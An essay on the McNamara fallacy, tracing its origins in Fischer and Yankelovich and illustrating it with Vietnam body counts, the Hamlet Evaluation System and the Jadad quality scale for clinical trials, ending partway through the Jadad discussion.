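# The McNamara fallacy: how a single number can make the evaluation of evidence look more rigorous than it is

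## What the McNamara fallacy is and where the name comes from

The McNamara fallacy, or quantitative fallacy, is the mistake of judging only by what can be measured and treating everything else as unimportant, or as though it did not exist. It is named after Robert McNamara, who was president of the Ford Motor Company and then US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, and who relied heavily on statistics in both jobs. Critics usually accuse managers and governments of the fallacy, but people who weigh evidence can make the same mistake. For example, someone who wants to know how strongly forty medical studies support a treatment may score each study for quality, rank the studies, and treat the ranking as the answer. Whether the ranking can be used that way depends on what the points are based on and whether the score can be checked against anything else.

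The idea has two origins, about a year apart: a book on how historians reason and a talk to sales executives.

### Fischer's quantitative fallacy

In *Historians' Fallacies*, the historian David Hackett Fischer (1970) catalogued the errors historians make. Among the bad criteria he lists for deciding which facts matter is the idea that "the facts which count best count most", meaning that the easier a fact is to quantify, the more important it is. Fischer connected this attitude with an epigram, perhaps apocryphal, in which the physicist Lord Kelvin said that whatever exists, exists in some quantity. Enthusiasts had amended it, Fischer wrote, so that a thing nobody can measure "does not exist significantly".

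Fischer thought every historian should count everything he could, using the best statistical method available. But he objected to letting the tools determine what matters, which he thought must always depend on the problem under study. Much of what historians want to explain consists of ideas and emotions, which nobody in 1970 knew how to measure. Fischer allowed that somebody might learn to measure them one day, but held that historians must acknowledge that they exist in the meantime. He pictured a ledger with one column for what can be counted and another for what is known only qualitatively, and he expected the qualitative column always to be longer.

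Fischer's clearest example is Richard Merritt's *Symbols of American Community* (1966). Merritt wanted to trace how the American colonists came to think of themselves as one community, so he counted how often American and British words and symbols appeared in seven colonial newspapers from 1735 to 1775. He concluded, among other things, that the feeling of community grew slowly, that British writers spoke of America before Americans did, and that the feeling came before any demand for common institutions. Fischer objected that how often a writer uses a word does not show how the writer feels about the thing it names. Merritt had not sufficiently considered the context of each mention, or even whether it was friendly or hostile. By the same standard, Adolf Hitler, who referred to Jews constantly, would appear to have had a sense of community with them, and so would the John Birch Society,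 a fiercely anti-communist American group, with the Communist Party.

Merritt knew of this weakness, since he had raised the Hitler case himself. The case does not prove his conclusions false. Printers who wrote "America" more often each decade may well have felt more American. But Fischer showed that the counts alone cannot support that conclusion, and that somebody has to read the passages. He doubted that sorting the mentions into favourable and unfavourable would have been enough.

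A second example is less clear. In a 1965 book on class in revolutionary America, Jackson Main counted property, incomes and occupations, and found that class rested more on property than on inherited status. Fischer replied that inherited status shows itself in things that are hard to count, such as deference, so a study based on countable things will be biased towards property. The bias could plausibly arise this way, but Fischer gave no independent evidence of how much deference mattered. He also granted that Main's claim was true to some degree and asked "in what degree?", which is itself a question about quantity.

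Fischer paired the quantitative fallacy with an opposite error, which he called the antinomian fallacy: the belief that the easiest facts to count matter least. Carl Bridenbaugh had warned against the "Bitch-Goddess QUANTIFICATION" in a presidential address to the American Historical Association. Arthur Schlesinger Jr. had written that almost all important questions are important precisely because they have no quantitative answer, which Fischer called an absurdity. How easily a fact can be counted is no reason to give it more or less weight. Fischer also saw a selective form of the error in the sociologist Barrington Moore, who had attacked three quantitative studies whose results went against his own account of modernisation. In Fischer's view, Moore came close to accepting statistics that helped him and rejecting those that did not. Others may be tempted to do the same, because anyone can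 answer an unwelcome number by saying that some things can't be measured. Fischer recommended using several methods together, so that each makes up for gaps in the others.

### Yankelovich's four steps

McNamara's name came in with Daniel Yankelovich, a social scientist and opinion pollster who ran his own research firm. In a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York he described what happens when people face a complex problem full of intangibles. They measure only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because the other parts are difficult or because they assume that those parts cannot matter much. He set out the decline in four steps and passed a verdict on each:

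1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is fine "as far as it goes".
2. Disregard the rest, or give it an arbitrary number. This is "artificial and misleading".
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. This is "blindness".
4. Say that what is hard to measure does not exist. This is "suicide".

Later writers disagree about when he said this. The speech, *The New Odds*, dates from 15 October 1971. The trade magazine *Sales Management* printed a version on 15 November as *Interpreting the New Life Styles*, and Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* takes both the definition and the four steps from that article. Two other sources are consistent with these dates. Kodak's president, G. B. Zornow (1971), gave his speech *The Meaning of Marketing* to the same club on the same day. Nason and Armstrong (1972), in *Role Conflict*, cite a *Wall Street Journal*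 item of 24 November 1971 for a talk Yankelovich gave to the club about the public's falling confidence in business. Neither source mentions the fallacy, but the magazine's date is enough to establish the year.

Many people cite *Corporate Priorities*, dated 1972, as the origin of the steps. Secret Agency Blog (2017), for example, quotes them from that text and places them in the aftermath of the Vietnam War, although American forces were still fighting there in 1972. If the steps do appear in *Corporate Priorities*, Yankelovich had already set them out earlier.

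The wording has also changed, and one change affects the meaning. In the speech, all four steps concern what people can or cannot *easily* measure. The magazine text, as Today in Science History transcribes it, omits "easily" from the step about disregarding things. The management writer Charles Handy includes it throughout in *The Empty Raincoat*, judging by the passage in Idiolect's *The McNamara Fallacy* (2005). But *Models!?* (Peters, 2013) copies a version from a book by the investor Jack Bogle that uses "cannot be measured" three times. The word "easily" makes the fault partly a lack of effort, and a natural remedy is to try harder and measure more. When it is dropped, the fault becomes forgetting that some things can't be measured at all, and the only remedy is judgement.

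The earlier wording fits what else is on record about Yankelovich, who made his living from surveys. In a 2000 interview, he recalled Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's complaint that the country measured too little. As Yankelovich told it, Moynihan said that what counts in American politics is what someone measures, and regretted that the country had no social indicators to set beside its economic ones.

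The case Yankelovich described came from Ford. According to Jono's summary of the magazine article in *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich had worked with the company in McNamara's time and had brought it research that combined figures with material on what small cars meant to people. When it assessed the research, the company dropped the material on meaning and kept the demographic figures, which mattered less. A commenter at Sketchplanations, the newsletter that carried the summary, concludes that Yankelovich took the name from this experience and not from McNamara's conduct of the Vietnam War. Yankelovich meant no personal attack, and called McNamara "a brilliant and dedicated man".

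Yankelovich was not criticizing only Ford, however. In the speech he granted that the strengths of McNamara's method were deservedly famous in business and government, but he warned that the fallacy threatened many parts of American life, including marketing. Few people in a New York audience in October 1971 could have heard McNamara's name without thinking of the Vietnam War. At most, the evidence shows that Yankelovich took his example from Ford and the name from McNamara's whole career. The popular account, in which he coined the term to explain the American defeat in Vietnam, cannot be right as it stands, because the defeat had not yet happened. The enemy body count, now the standard illustration, seems to have become associated with the term later.

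Fischer wrote about how historians reach false conclusions about the past, and Yankelovich about how managers make bad decisions, such as the one about small cars. Later writers merged the two ideas, and by the time O'Mahony (2017) wrote about medicine, the two names were synonyms. Yankelovich's four steps are short and quotable, and they became widely known, but later writers mostly left out Fischer's insistence on counting everything one can and his warning about the antinomian fallacy. Yankelovich also made a point that is missing from Fischer's definition, which is that people sometimes make up a number for what they cannot easily measure and then treat it like the real ones.

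### How a number comes to replace a judgement

Suppose a buyer has to choose between two used cars and wants the one in better mechanical condition. Condition is hard to see, so the buyer chooses three features that are easy to look up (mileage, age and service record) and gives each car from zero to five points on each. Car A has low mileage, is fairly new, and has almost no service record, so it gets 5, 4 and 1. Car B is older and has gone further, but a garage has serviced it every year, so it gets 2, 2 and 5. The buyer then sets a weight for each feature, which is how much that feature counts, and adds up:

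score = (*w*₁ × mileage points) + (*w*₂ × age points) + (*w*₃ × service points)

The result is a composite score. If every weight is 1, car A gets 10 points out of 15 and car B gets 9. The buyer sets the passing threshold at two-thirds of the maximum, which is 10 points, so A passes and B fails. If the service record counts double, the maximum rises to 20 and the threshold to 13.3. Car A then gets 11 and fails, and car B gets 14 and passes, although neither car has changed.

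Giving each item equal weight is a judgment that a full service record is worth exactly as much as very low mileage. Anything the buyer left out, such as engine noise, implicitly has a weight of zero. Adding the points assumes that strengths make up for weaknesses, so low mileage can offset a history of neglect. Newer cars also tend to have lower mileage, so scoring both age and mileage rewards them twice for much the same merit. With a threshold, a difference of one point, which may be arbitrary, can decide whether a car counts as good or bad.

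This does little harm while the buyer remembers it. The harm comes when the buyer tells a friend that A passed and B failed. The friend, who never saw the points or the weights, takes the result as a fact about the cars. Nearly everyone who uses a score in a large organisation or a scientific literature is in the friend's position.

Yankelovich's objection to arbitrary numbers applies here, but there is a fair reply to it. A reader of Idiolect answered the four steps by arguing that an inaccurate measure of something important is better than none, as long as people realise it is inaccurate. A buyer who gives the sound of the engine three points on a hunch at least includes the engine in the total. But this reply holds only if people know that the three points are a guess, and that knowledge is the first thing lost when the total is passed on to someone else.

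A few terms help explain what can go wrong. Mileage is a *proxy*, something the buyer measures in place of the thing he wants to know. *Reliability* is the degree to which different raters or repeated measurements agree. Mileage is very reliable, because two people who read the same odometer will write down the same figure. *Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Mileage does less well here, because short winter trips wear an engine more than the same distance on a motorway. A *criterion* is an independent outcome used to check a measure, such as the repair bills over the next two years. With the bills for a few hundred cars, a buyer could find out whether the score predicts them and which weights predict them best.

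Reliability is easier to demonstrate than validity because it takes only a second reader. But a reliable score isn't necessarily valid. Two buyers who follow the same scoring sheet may give every car on the lot the same score and both be wrong about which ones will break down.

A judgement about a car can eventually be checked against the bills, but a judgement about how far a body of evidence supports a conclusion often has no such check, or gets one only years later, when larger and better studies settle the matter. Until then, assessors can agree closely on a score without anyone knowing whether the high-scoring studies are closer to the truth. Quality scores for clinical trials have this problem. Without a check, disputes about the weights can be settled only by arguing about the subject itself, which takes the judgement the score was supposed to make unnecessary.

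### Goodhart's law and the streetlight

Two other ideas often appear alongside the McNamara fallacy, and both differ from it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, usually states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies only when someone responds to the measure. For example, a car dealer who learns that buyers go by mileage has a reason to wind back the odometer. The McNamara fallacy can occur without any such response. Fischer found the quantitative fallacy in Merritt's book, although the colonial printers whose words Merritt counted had been dead for well over a century and could not have changed their vocabulary in response to his count.

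Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, distinguishes between using data for diagnosis and using it to reward and punish. A police department that studies crime reports to decide where to send its cars is using them for diagnosis. When managers use figures to reward and punish, the people under them start to maximise the figures at the expense of the purpose. In England, the Department of Health penalised hospitals whose emergency patients waited more than four hours. Some hospitals responded by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of admission. Such responses will spoil waiting time as a measure even if the officials who set the target know it is only a proxy.

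The two faults can occur together. In Vietnam, Jono notes, many officers believed the body counts were inflated. Such inflation is an example of Goodhart's law, and the counts already left out the enemy's morale and political support.

The other neighbouring idea comes from a story that Fischer took from the philosopher Abraham Kaplan. A drunkard looks for his house key under a street lamp, although he dropped it some distance away, because the light is better there. Fischer used the story to illustrate the quantitative fallacy, but it fits only in part. The drunkard searches in the wrong place, but he knows where he dropped the key, and if he gave up he would presumably admit that he had not found it. To commit the fallacy, he would also have to decide that nothing in the dark mattered, or that a bottle top he found under the lamp would open the lock. A researcher is also searching under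 the lamp when she studies what she can measure because nobody can yet measure the rest. She commits no fallacy if she reports that limit with her results, and much sound science is done this way.

### The term in medicine

Doctors and dentists seem to have learned the term largely through Handy. Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits him with popularising it and acknowledges that Yankelovich had described the fallacy earlier. Kelleher dates Handy's *The Empty Raincoat* to 1984 in his text but to 1994 in his reference list, and a newspaper review by Beddowes (1994), *The dilemma of not being where we hoped*, confirms the later year. Michael Basler used the name in the *BMJ* in 2009, in *Utility of the McNamara fallacy*.

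O'Mahony applied the term to hospitals, using death rates, the targets of Britain's National Health Service and quality assurance as examples. He summarized the fallacy as "if it cannot be measured, it is not important", which is Yankelovich's third step without the word "easily".

Hospital death rates show how even a careful statistic can be open to the charge of the McNamara fallacy. The usual measure, the standardised mortality ratio, compares the number of deaths in a hospital with the number expected given its patients, and serves as a proxy for the quality of care. A study in the *BMJ* by researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London tested the ratio against a more direct measure, the deaths that better care could have avoided, and found that it did not reflect them accurately. Three academics at the University of York, commenting on the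 study, argued that further adjustment would not fix the ratio, because hospitals make recording errors, risk varies between hospitals, performance varies between departments of the same hospital, and some districts offer patients other places to die. A hospital with a good hospice nearby, for example, will record fewer deaths than one without, whatever the standard of care on its wards.

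## Body counts and hamlet scores in the Vietnam War

The best-known statistic of the Vietnam War was the body count, the number of enemy dead that American units reported. It recorded something real but could still mislead. From 1967, the American command also gave nearly every hamlet in South Vietnam a monthly grade for security and development. Critics tend to cite the two together, although the body count was a tally of one thing and the hamlet grade was a composite score. The Army paid for a test of the hamlet grade.

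### The body count

The United States sent ground troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to defend its government against the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, and the North Vietnamese army that supported them. The war had no front line, so commanders could not follow it by marking captured ground on a map. General William Westmoreland, who led the American forces, fought a war of attrition. He aimed to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy would be losing soldiers faster than it could replace them. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

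enemy strength next month = enemy strength this month + replacements − losses

The body count estimated only part of the enemy's losses, which also included prisoners, deserters and the badly wounded. It did not measure replacements, so it could rise even as the enemy force grew. The tactics that raised losses could also raise replacements. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2016) estimated the effect of bombing on hamlets late in the war. Going from no bombing to the average amount made a hamlet 27 percentage points more likely to have a local Viet Cong guerrilla squad, when 38 percent of the hamlets in the sample had one. This estimate doesn't show how many recruits each reported death produced, but it suggests that the body count could improve while the war got worse.

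After a fight, the unit counted the bodies it could find, or estimated the number, and sent the figure up the chain of command. The enemy carried off many of its dead, which would make the count too low. But soldiers could not always tell a dead guerrilla from a dead farmer and had good reason to report a guerrilla, which would make it too high. The officers who did the counting would also be judged by the count. Dell and Querubin relied on a wide range of American wartime files but call the figures for Viet Cong casualties unreliable.

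The best evidence that officers distrusted the counts comes from a survey by Douglas Kinnard, an Army general who served in Vietnam and became an academic after retiring. According to War Room, the online journal of the Army War College, Kinnard sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Sixty-seven percent responded, and he interviewed twenty of the generals in person, according to the description of his book, *The War Managers*, at the bookseller World of Books.

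Sixty-one percent of the generals who answered said that the body count was inflated, but accounts differ on the wording. An obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), quotes Kinnard as telling the *Washington Post* that they called it "grossly exaggerated". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* gives the answer as "often inflated", as does a review by MIM, a Maoist group, which cites the pages of the book. The milder wording probably comes from the questionnaire. MIM's openly partisan reviewer also reports that 55 percent of the generals used the word "misleading".

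A third of the generals Kinnard approached did not reply, but even if all of them had thought the counts honest, about 41 percent of the whole group would still have said otherwise. Many of those who distrusted the counts must also have accepted "search and destroy", the main tactic of attrition, at least for a time. HistoryNet reports that 38 percent of the generals called the tactic sound, 26 percent thought it sound at first but not later, and 32 percent rejected it as unsound.

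The survey records how many generals believed that inflation was common, but it cannot show how large the inflation was. Some of the generals were describing other people's conduct. One wrote of a division commander whose reports he had never trusted. Another said that many commanders had sent false reports to avoid losing their posts. Kinnard once overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders weren't. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, did not give in to this pressure. He said that he did not know his division's body count and did not much care.

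Faking made the body count worse, but an honest count would have had the same gap where replacements should be.

### Lansdale's x-factor

Many accounts of the fallacy include a story about McNamara and Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general with long experience of guerrilla war in the Philippines and Vietnam. In the early 1960s, McNamara showed Lansdale a list of the figures he meant to use to follow the war. Lansdale told him that he had left out the most important item, how the Vietnamese people felt, and suggested calling it the x-factor. McNamara pencilled it in. In the popular version, he then erased it, reasoning that something he could not measure could not be important.

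The story comes from Lansdale's side and was told years later, not recorded at the time. It may still be true, but the erasure matches the last two of Yankelovich's four steps almost too neatly, and it is hard to reconcile with what McNamara did later. In October 1966 he asked the CIA to design a system for measuring progress in the countryside. According to *Sensing, Territory, Population*, by the geographer Oliver Belcher, McNamara had admired a paper system in which the US Marines recorded, among other things, villagers' attitudes to the government. If he had once decided that the x-factor did not exist, he had changed his mind by then. In 1966 he could instead be accused of Yankelovich's second step, giving an arbitrary number to something hard to measure.

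### How a hamlet got its grade

A hamlet in South Vietnam was a cluster of houses, and several hamlets made up a village. The Hamlet Evaluation System covered more than 11,000 hamlets. Three people designed it in two weeks because McNamara wanted it running by 1 January 1967.

The hamlet scores were meant to solve a real problem. Until then, American advisers had typed narrative reports on their provinces and districts, and some reports ran to hundreds of pages. Few commanders read them, and nobody had a method for combining them. As early as 1962, an official had complained that observers disagreed widely about how the government was doing, probably because they had seen different parts of the country, and called for a system "to regularize observations".

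Each month an American adviser in each district graded every hamlet there on a worksheet with eighteen indicators, three under each of six headings. Three headings covered security (Viet Cong military activity, Viet Cong political activity, and the strength of friendly forces), and three covered development (administration and politics, health and education, and the economy). The adviser gave each indicator a letter from E, the worst, to A. For economic improvement, E meant no programmes had started, and A meant most were well advanced in response to popular demand. The worksheet also had space for the adviser's level of confidence and comments. Provincial staff reviewed the sheets and sent them to Saigon, where clerks put the data on punch cards.

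A hamlet's overall grade was the average of its eighteen indicators, with A worth five points and E worth one. Hamlets under Viet Cong control formed a separate category. Analysts then added up the hamlets' populations. Officials usually counted everyone in an A, B or C hamlet as living in relative security, and the percentage of the population in those hamlets became the headline figure for the whole country.

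Suppose a hamlet gets a D, or two points, on all nine security indicators and a B, or four points, on all nine development indicators. Its average is three points, or a C, so its residents count as "relatively secure". Like the used-car score, this average assumes that strengths offset weaknesses, so a school, a clinic and a busy market can make up for the presence of guerrillas. The headline figure could therefore hide the danger it was meant to measure.

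### The Army's test of the grades

In 1967 the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a private research firm, to find out how far it could trust the grades. In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) tested the grades' reliability by asking whether other observers saw a hamlet as the adviser did. They wrote on the first page of their summary that they had no criterion for how pacified a hamlet was, and that without one "validity is impossible to prove".

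From August 1967, teams of officers and civilian analysts visited forty districts, 18 percent of those with advisers. They picked districts that covered a range of conditions but did not try to represent the country proportionately. In 28 of the districts, a separate group of Saigon University students interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The two groups stayed apart in the field so that local people would not connect them. The researchers turned the interviews into grades on the same scale in three ways: the average of the residents' answers, the average of the hamlet chief's answers, and the analysts' own judgement, which had to stay within the limits set by the two averages.

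They then correlated each set with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Compared with the advisers' grades | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet residents | 0.07 | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

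Pool and colleagues called the security ratings highly reliable, which is generous for a correlation of 0.53. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two sets of ratings have in common, which here is 28 percent. For the analysts' and advisers' views of development, it is 2 percent. The overall grade, which fed the national figure, agreed less well with the chiefs' and analysts' grades than its security half did alone, so adding the development indicators had made it less reliable.

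The researchers also argued that the system was "basically sound" because so many of the advisers' grades fell within one letter of the others. Their own comparison with chance undermines this argument. The advisers' grades came within one letter of the residents' in 68.9 percent of hamlets, but unrelated grades with the same distributions would have done so in 66.8 percent.

The advisers' ratings may have been more accurate than the correlations suggest. The comparison ratings were themselves rough, as Pool and colleagues pointed out, and the sample probably lowered the correlations too. More than four-fifths of the hamlets were rated B or C, and the interviewers could not safely enter any that were rated E or under Viet Cong control, so the largest contrasts were missing. But eighteen of the forty advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources, which may have raised the correlations.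 Where an adviser got his information from the chief, agreement between them is weak evidence that the rating was accurate.

Interviews with the advisers revealed some sources of the disagreement. Seventy percent had difficulty fitting what they saw into the worksheet's categories. One indicator depended on how long Viet Cong forces would take to reach a hamlet, but advisers did not know whether to assume travel on foot or by motorised sampan. Others remarked that an A for development would be hard to earn in many parts of the United States. Advisers spent between 45 minutes and 40 hours a month filling in the report.

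Pool and colleagues concluded that "advisors are not inflating their ratings", and they found no upward drift over an adviser's tour of duty. This looks right for security, where the advisers were if anything slightly gloomier than the other raters, but they were substantially more optimistic about development. In seven of the 28 districts the adviser's average development rating was more than a letter grade above the analysts', and in only one was it that far below. Ratings that far above the analysts' were more common among advisers who had been in their district for more than three months (six of seventeen) than among those who had been there for less time (one of eleven).

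Optimistic advisers were not necessarily inflating their scores, however, since an adviser who knew his district well might have had grounds for optimism. Three of the seven most thorough collectors of information were optimists, compared with one of the six least thorough. Neither pattern is strong evidence with numbers this small. Pool and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed intensive studies of five or six hamlets to settle who was right. They also recommended that the Army judge advisers on candour and accuracy rather than on progress, which suggests that they saw a temptation to inflate scores, even though they did not find that advisers had done so.

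So the evidence of dishonesty is much weaker for the hamlet grades than for the body count. The study's doubtful step was to endorse the total after finding moderate agreement about security and almost none about development.

### The 1970 revision

A consulting firm then rebuilt the system. The new version ran as a pilot in 1969, and planners began receiving its scores in 1970. Advisers now answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions instead of grading hamlets, and a computer in Saigon turned their answers into a score. Many of the questions were about things the advisers could check. Dell and Querubin's *Data Appendix* lists examples, such as whether any households had access to motor vehicles and whether farmland lay idle because of bad security.

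It did so by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The designers sorted most of the questions into nineteen groups, or submodels. For each group the computer began by assuming that a hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A to E. It then used a table showing how often each answer would come from a hamlet of each class:

probability of a class, given the answers ∝ P(answer 1 | class) × P(answer 2 | class) × …

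Suppose that an adviser reports no armed guerrillas, and that the table expects this answer from 80 percent of A hamlets, 60 percent of B, 40 percent of C, 20 percent of D and none of E. Dividing each figure by their total gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The computer multiplied each probability by the points for its class and added up the results:

(0.4 × 5) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.1 × 2) + (0 × 1) = 4.0

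The hamlet gets a B on that submodel. The computer rounded each result to the nearest whole number, then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until a single score remained. It averaged pairs of scores and rounded the average down.

Because of the rounding, a difference of 0.01 on one submodel could change a hamlet's combined score by a full point. Scores of 4.7 and 4.5 on two submodels both round to 5 and combine to 5, but 4.7 and 4.49 round to 5 and 4, which combine to 4. The losses could also accumulate. Four submodel scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 average 4, but when they are combined in pairs, 5 and 4 give 4, 4 and 3 give 3, and those two results combine to 3.

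The tables of probabilities came from a questionnaire for military field officers, which said they had been chosen to help design "a Bayesian processor". Their answers varied greatly, and the probabilities often did not add up to one. John Penquite, the chief designer, concluded that there were no experts on Vietnam. His team threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. The firm ran out of time before considering how to combine the submodels, and put that part together in a hurry.

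The revision made the system harder to manipulate. The command kept the probabilities secret from the people in the field, so advisers could not easily tell which answers would raise a score. But the score still depended on judgement. The designers had moved that judgement from an adviser who lived in the district to officers filling in a form about hamlets in general, and then into a machine, where nobody who read the score could see it.

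Some of those readers planned air strikes, and Dell and Querubin found that they considered the overall score, among other things, when they allotted the week's bombing missions. The computer never printed the unrounded figures, so a planner could not tell a hamlet that had just missed a grade from one that had missed it by a wide margin. Hamlets just below a threshold had been similar to those just above it. In the next quarter, the share of months in which bombs or shells landed near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for the hamlets just below, against an average of 28 percent. The bombing made security worse, which lowered the next score and made more bombing likely.

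### Critics and users of the hamlet data

The harshest critics of the system reject the whole approach. Ben Connable of the RAND Corporation, in *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), argued that a figure that is meaningful in one district loses its meaning when headquarters adds it to figures from places with different conditions. He wanted commanders at each level to write assessments that preserved the local context. Mushen and Schroden (2014), in *Are We Winning?*, a history of how the American military has tried to measure progress, judge that the Vietnam measures were highly unreliable and left no room for qualitative judgement. The claim that they left no room for judgement is too strong for the hamlet grades of 1967, which were an adviser's judgement written as letters, but it fits the revised system better.

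In an earlier study for the Defense Department, *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam*, Cooper, Corson and colleagues (1972) found that computerised reporting was a vast improvement on what came before. Standard questions made reports uniform and easy to check, and made it harder for an adviser to impress his superiors with a favourable opinion. But the system wasted experienced advisers' knowledge and could leave them unsure what to do about a bad score. Its output was also too elaborate for busy policymakers. Cooper and colleagues complained of "statistical overkill" and recommended something between the hamlet system and ordinary embassy reporting, at a fraction of the cost.

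The best defence of the data comes from political scientists who have used them. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, compared violence against civilians with who controlled each hamlet. The insurgents killed selectively, mostly where they were dominant but not in full control. American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mostly in the areas that the insurgents held most firmly. There was less violence in the most contested areas than in either of these. Treating a low number of violent incidents as a sign of government control would therefore have been a serious mistake, and showing this required a separate measure of control.

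In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) followed more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969 to see what bombing achieved. Of the hamlets under moderate insurgent control in July, nearly half of those not bombed in September had moved towards the government by December, compared with about 39 percent of those bombed. Among hamlets under full insurgent control, 74 percent of those bombed stayed that way, compared with 51 percent of the others. To check whether the bombs had simply fallen where the government was already losing, they allowed for the state of the surrounding district and tried several other methods, and the result held.

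They also answered the charge that the ratings flattered the American side. If advisers had raised every hamlet's rating by the same amount, comparisons between hamlets would not have changed. The bombing records came from a different agency, so nobody could easily have adjusted the two to match. Someone trying to make the war effort look good would also be unlikely to want this result.

This defence would fail if bombing affected the ratings, for example if an adviser heard of an air strike and assumed that the Viet Cong were there. Dell and Querubin provide a partial check by finding similar effects in opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers and in military records that other staff collected independently of the hamlet system. This is the closest anyone has come to the criterion that Pool and colleagues lacked.

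The defence does not extend to everything the critics attack. The researchers who learned most from the system looked at the separate parts of the overall score. Kocher and colleagues avoided the 1967 version, which they considered highly subjective, and used the revised one. Instead of the overall score, they used one component, which rated the presence and activity of Viet Cong military units near a hamlet. Dell and Querubin used the overall score to find out which hamlets the planners would bomb, and the answers to individual questions to find out what happened afterwards.

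### Measuring, adding up and reading

McNamara never gave up his belief in measurement. In his memoir, *In Retrospect* (1995), he called monitoring progress a basic principle of good management, said that it had been very badly handled in Vietnam, and took a share of the blame. He granted that nobody can quantify honour or beauty, but "things you can count, you ought to count", and in a war of attrition those included deaths. Fischer, who wanted historians to count everything they could, might have agreed. But honour and beauty are strange examples for a war whose outcome depended on the loyalty of villagers, and in his defence of counting he does not address the replacements that the body count left out.

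McNamara could discount a large number when he wanted to. Dell and Querubin quote him telling colleagues in early 1968 that the bombing campaign had been "worth nothing", even though it had dropped more bombs than fell on Europe in all of the Second World War.

The body count's problems began with the measurement itself. It left out half of what the strategy depended on, and the people who supplied it had strong reasons to exaggerate. The hamlet system measured security tolerably and development poorly, and it misled most when it combined the two. A commander who received both grades for each hamlet would have known more than one who received only their average, without any extra data being collected.

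It is harder to blame the numbers for displacing better reports, because commanders left the narrative reports unread even before the hamlet system existed. Looking back to the years of French rule, Cooper and colleagues thought officials in Washington had repeatedly lacked sound reporting from the field. They also warned that even good reporting is useless to people who will not accept bad news.

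Officials did not make full use of the figures either. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, wrote in 1970 that Vietnam was the "least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory" and that full use of the hamlet data might have to wait for academics, which proved true. While it was still bombing, the American military had the data for the simplest of Kocher and colleagues' comparisons, which requires only the hamlets' ratings in July and December and a record of where the bombs fell in September.

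## Quality scores for clinical trials

Medical researchers have scored studies much as the American command scored hamlets. In a systematic review, researchers gather all the trials they can find of a treatment, and often pool the results in a meta-analysis. Some trials are better run than others, so the reviewers must decide how far to trust each one. From the 1980s, many did this by giving each trial points for its methods and adding them up.

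### Why reviewers began to score trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment, so the groups should be alike in other respects. But a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the treatment he thinks inferior may keep a promising patient out of the trial. Allocation concealment is meant to prevent this by keeping the next assignment secret from whoever enrols the patients. Jüni, Altman and Egger (2001), in *Assessing the quality of controlled clinical trials*, note that staff may still open the envelopes containing the assignments or hold them up to a bright light. Blinding keeps patients, carers or the people who assess the outcome from knowing who got which treatment, because that knowledge can affect what they report. Withdrawals can also bias the results, since the patients who leave may be the ones with severe side effects.

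Reviewers wanted to allow for these flaws in a way that others could repeat. In *Assessing the Quality of Reports of Randomized Clinical Trials*, Jadad, Moore and colleagues (1996) wrote that the theoretical advantage of a scale over a checklist was that it gave a number anyone could replicate and use in a review. They also admitted that its main disadvantage was that hardly any evidence supported the choice of items or the points for each. Of the 25 scales in a then-recent survey, only one had been developed using established procedures for designing a measuring instrument.

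### How the Jadad scale awards points

Jadad and colleagues used those procedures to build a scale of their own, which became the most popular of all. A rater reads the report of a trial, in ten minutes or less, and gives it between zero and five points:

- One point if the report describes the trial as randomised, and another if it describes a suitable way of generating the random sequence, such as a computer. The trial loses a point if the method was unsuitable, such as going by date of birth.
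- One point if the report describes the trial as double blind, with a second point, or a deduction, on the same principle.
- One point if the report gives the number of withdrawals in each group and the reasons for them.

Six judges at or around a pain clinic in Oxford proposed 49 items and agreed on eleven. Fourteen raters then applied the eleven to 36 reports of pain research. The researchers dropped any item credited in fewer than 15 percent or more than 85 percent of the ratings, because such an item does little to separate good reports from bad ones. Six items remained, and the researchers kept the three that related directly to bias.

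Jadad and colleagues checked allocation concealment separately and found it in only 6 percent of ratings, so it would have failed the 15 percent rule. The rule makes sense for an instrument meant to sort reports. But how rarely reports mention a safeguard doesn't affect how much its absence distorts the result, and the researchers themselves cited a study of 250 trials in which poor concealment was associated with larger apparent benefits. Their instructions say that investigators should be unable to predict the next treatment, which implies concealment, but a rater can easily miss the implication.

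The raters agreed fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. To test validity, the researchers compared seven reports that colleagues had already judged excellent, which averaged 3.4, with six judged poor, which averaged 0.7, and 23 picked at random, which averaged 2.7. This shows that the scores match what people in the field already thought of the reports, but not that high-scoring trials come closer to the truth about a treatment. All six judges who designed the scale were also among the raters. Raters who could see the names of the authors and journals gave higher scores than raters who could not (2.7 against 2.3) and agreed with one another less, so they probably gave some points for reputation.

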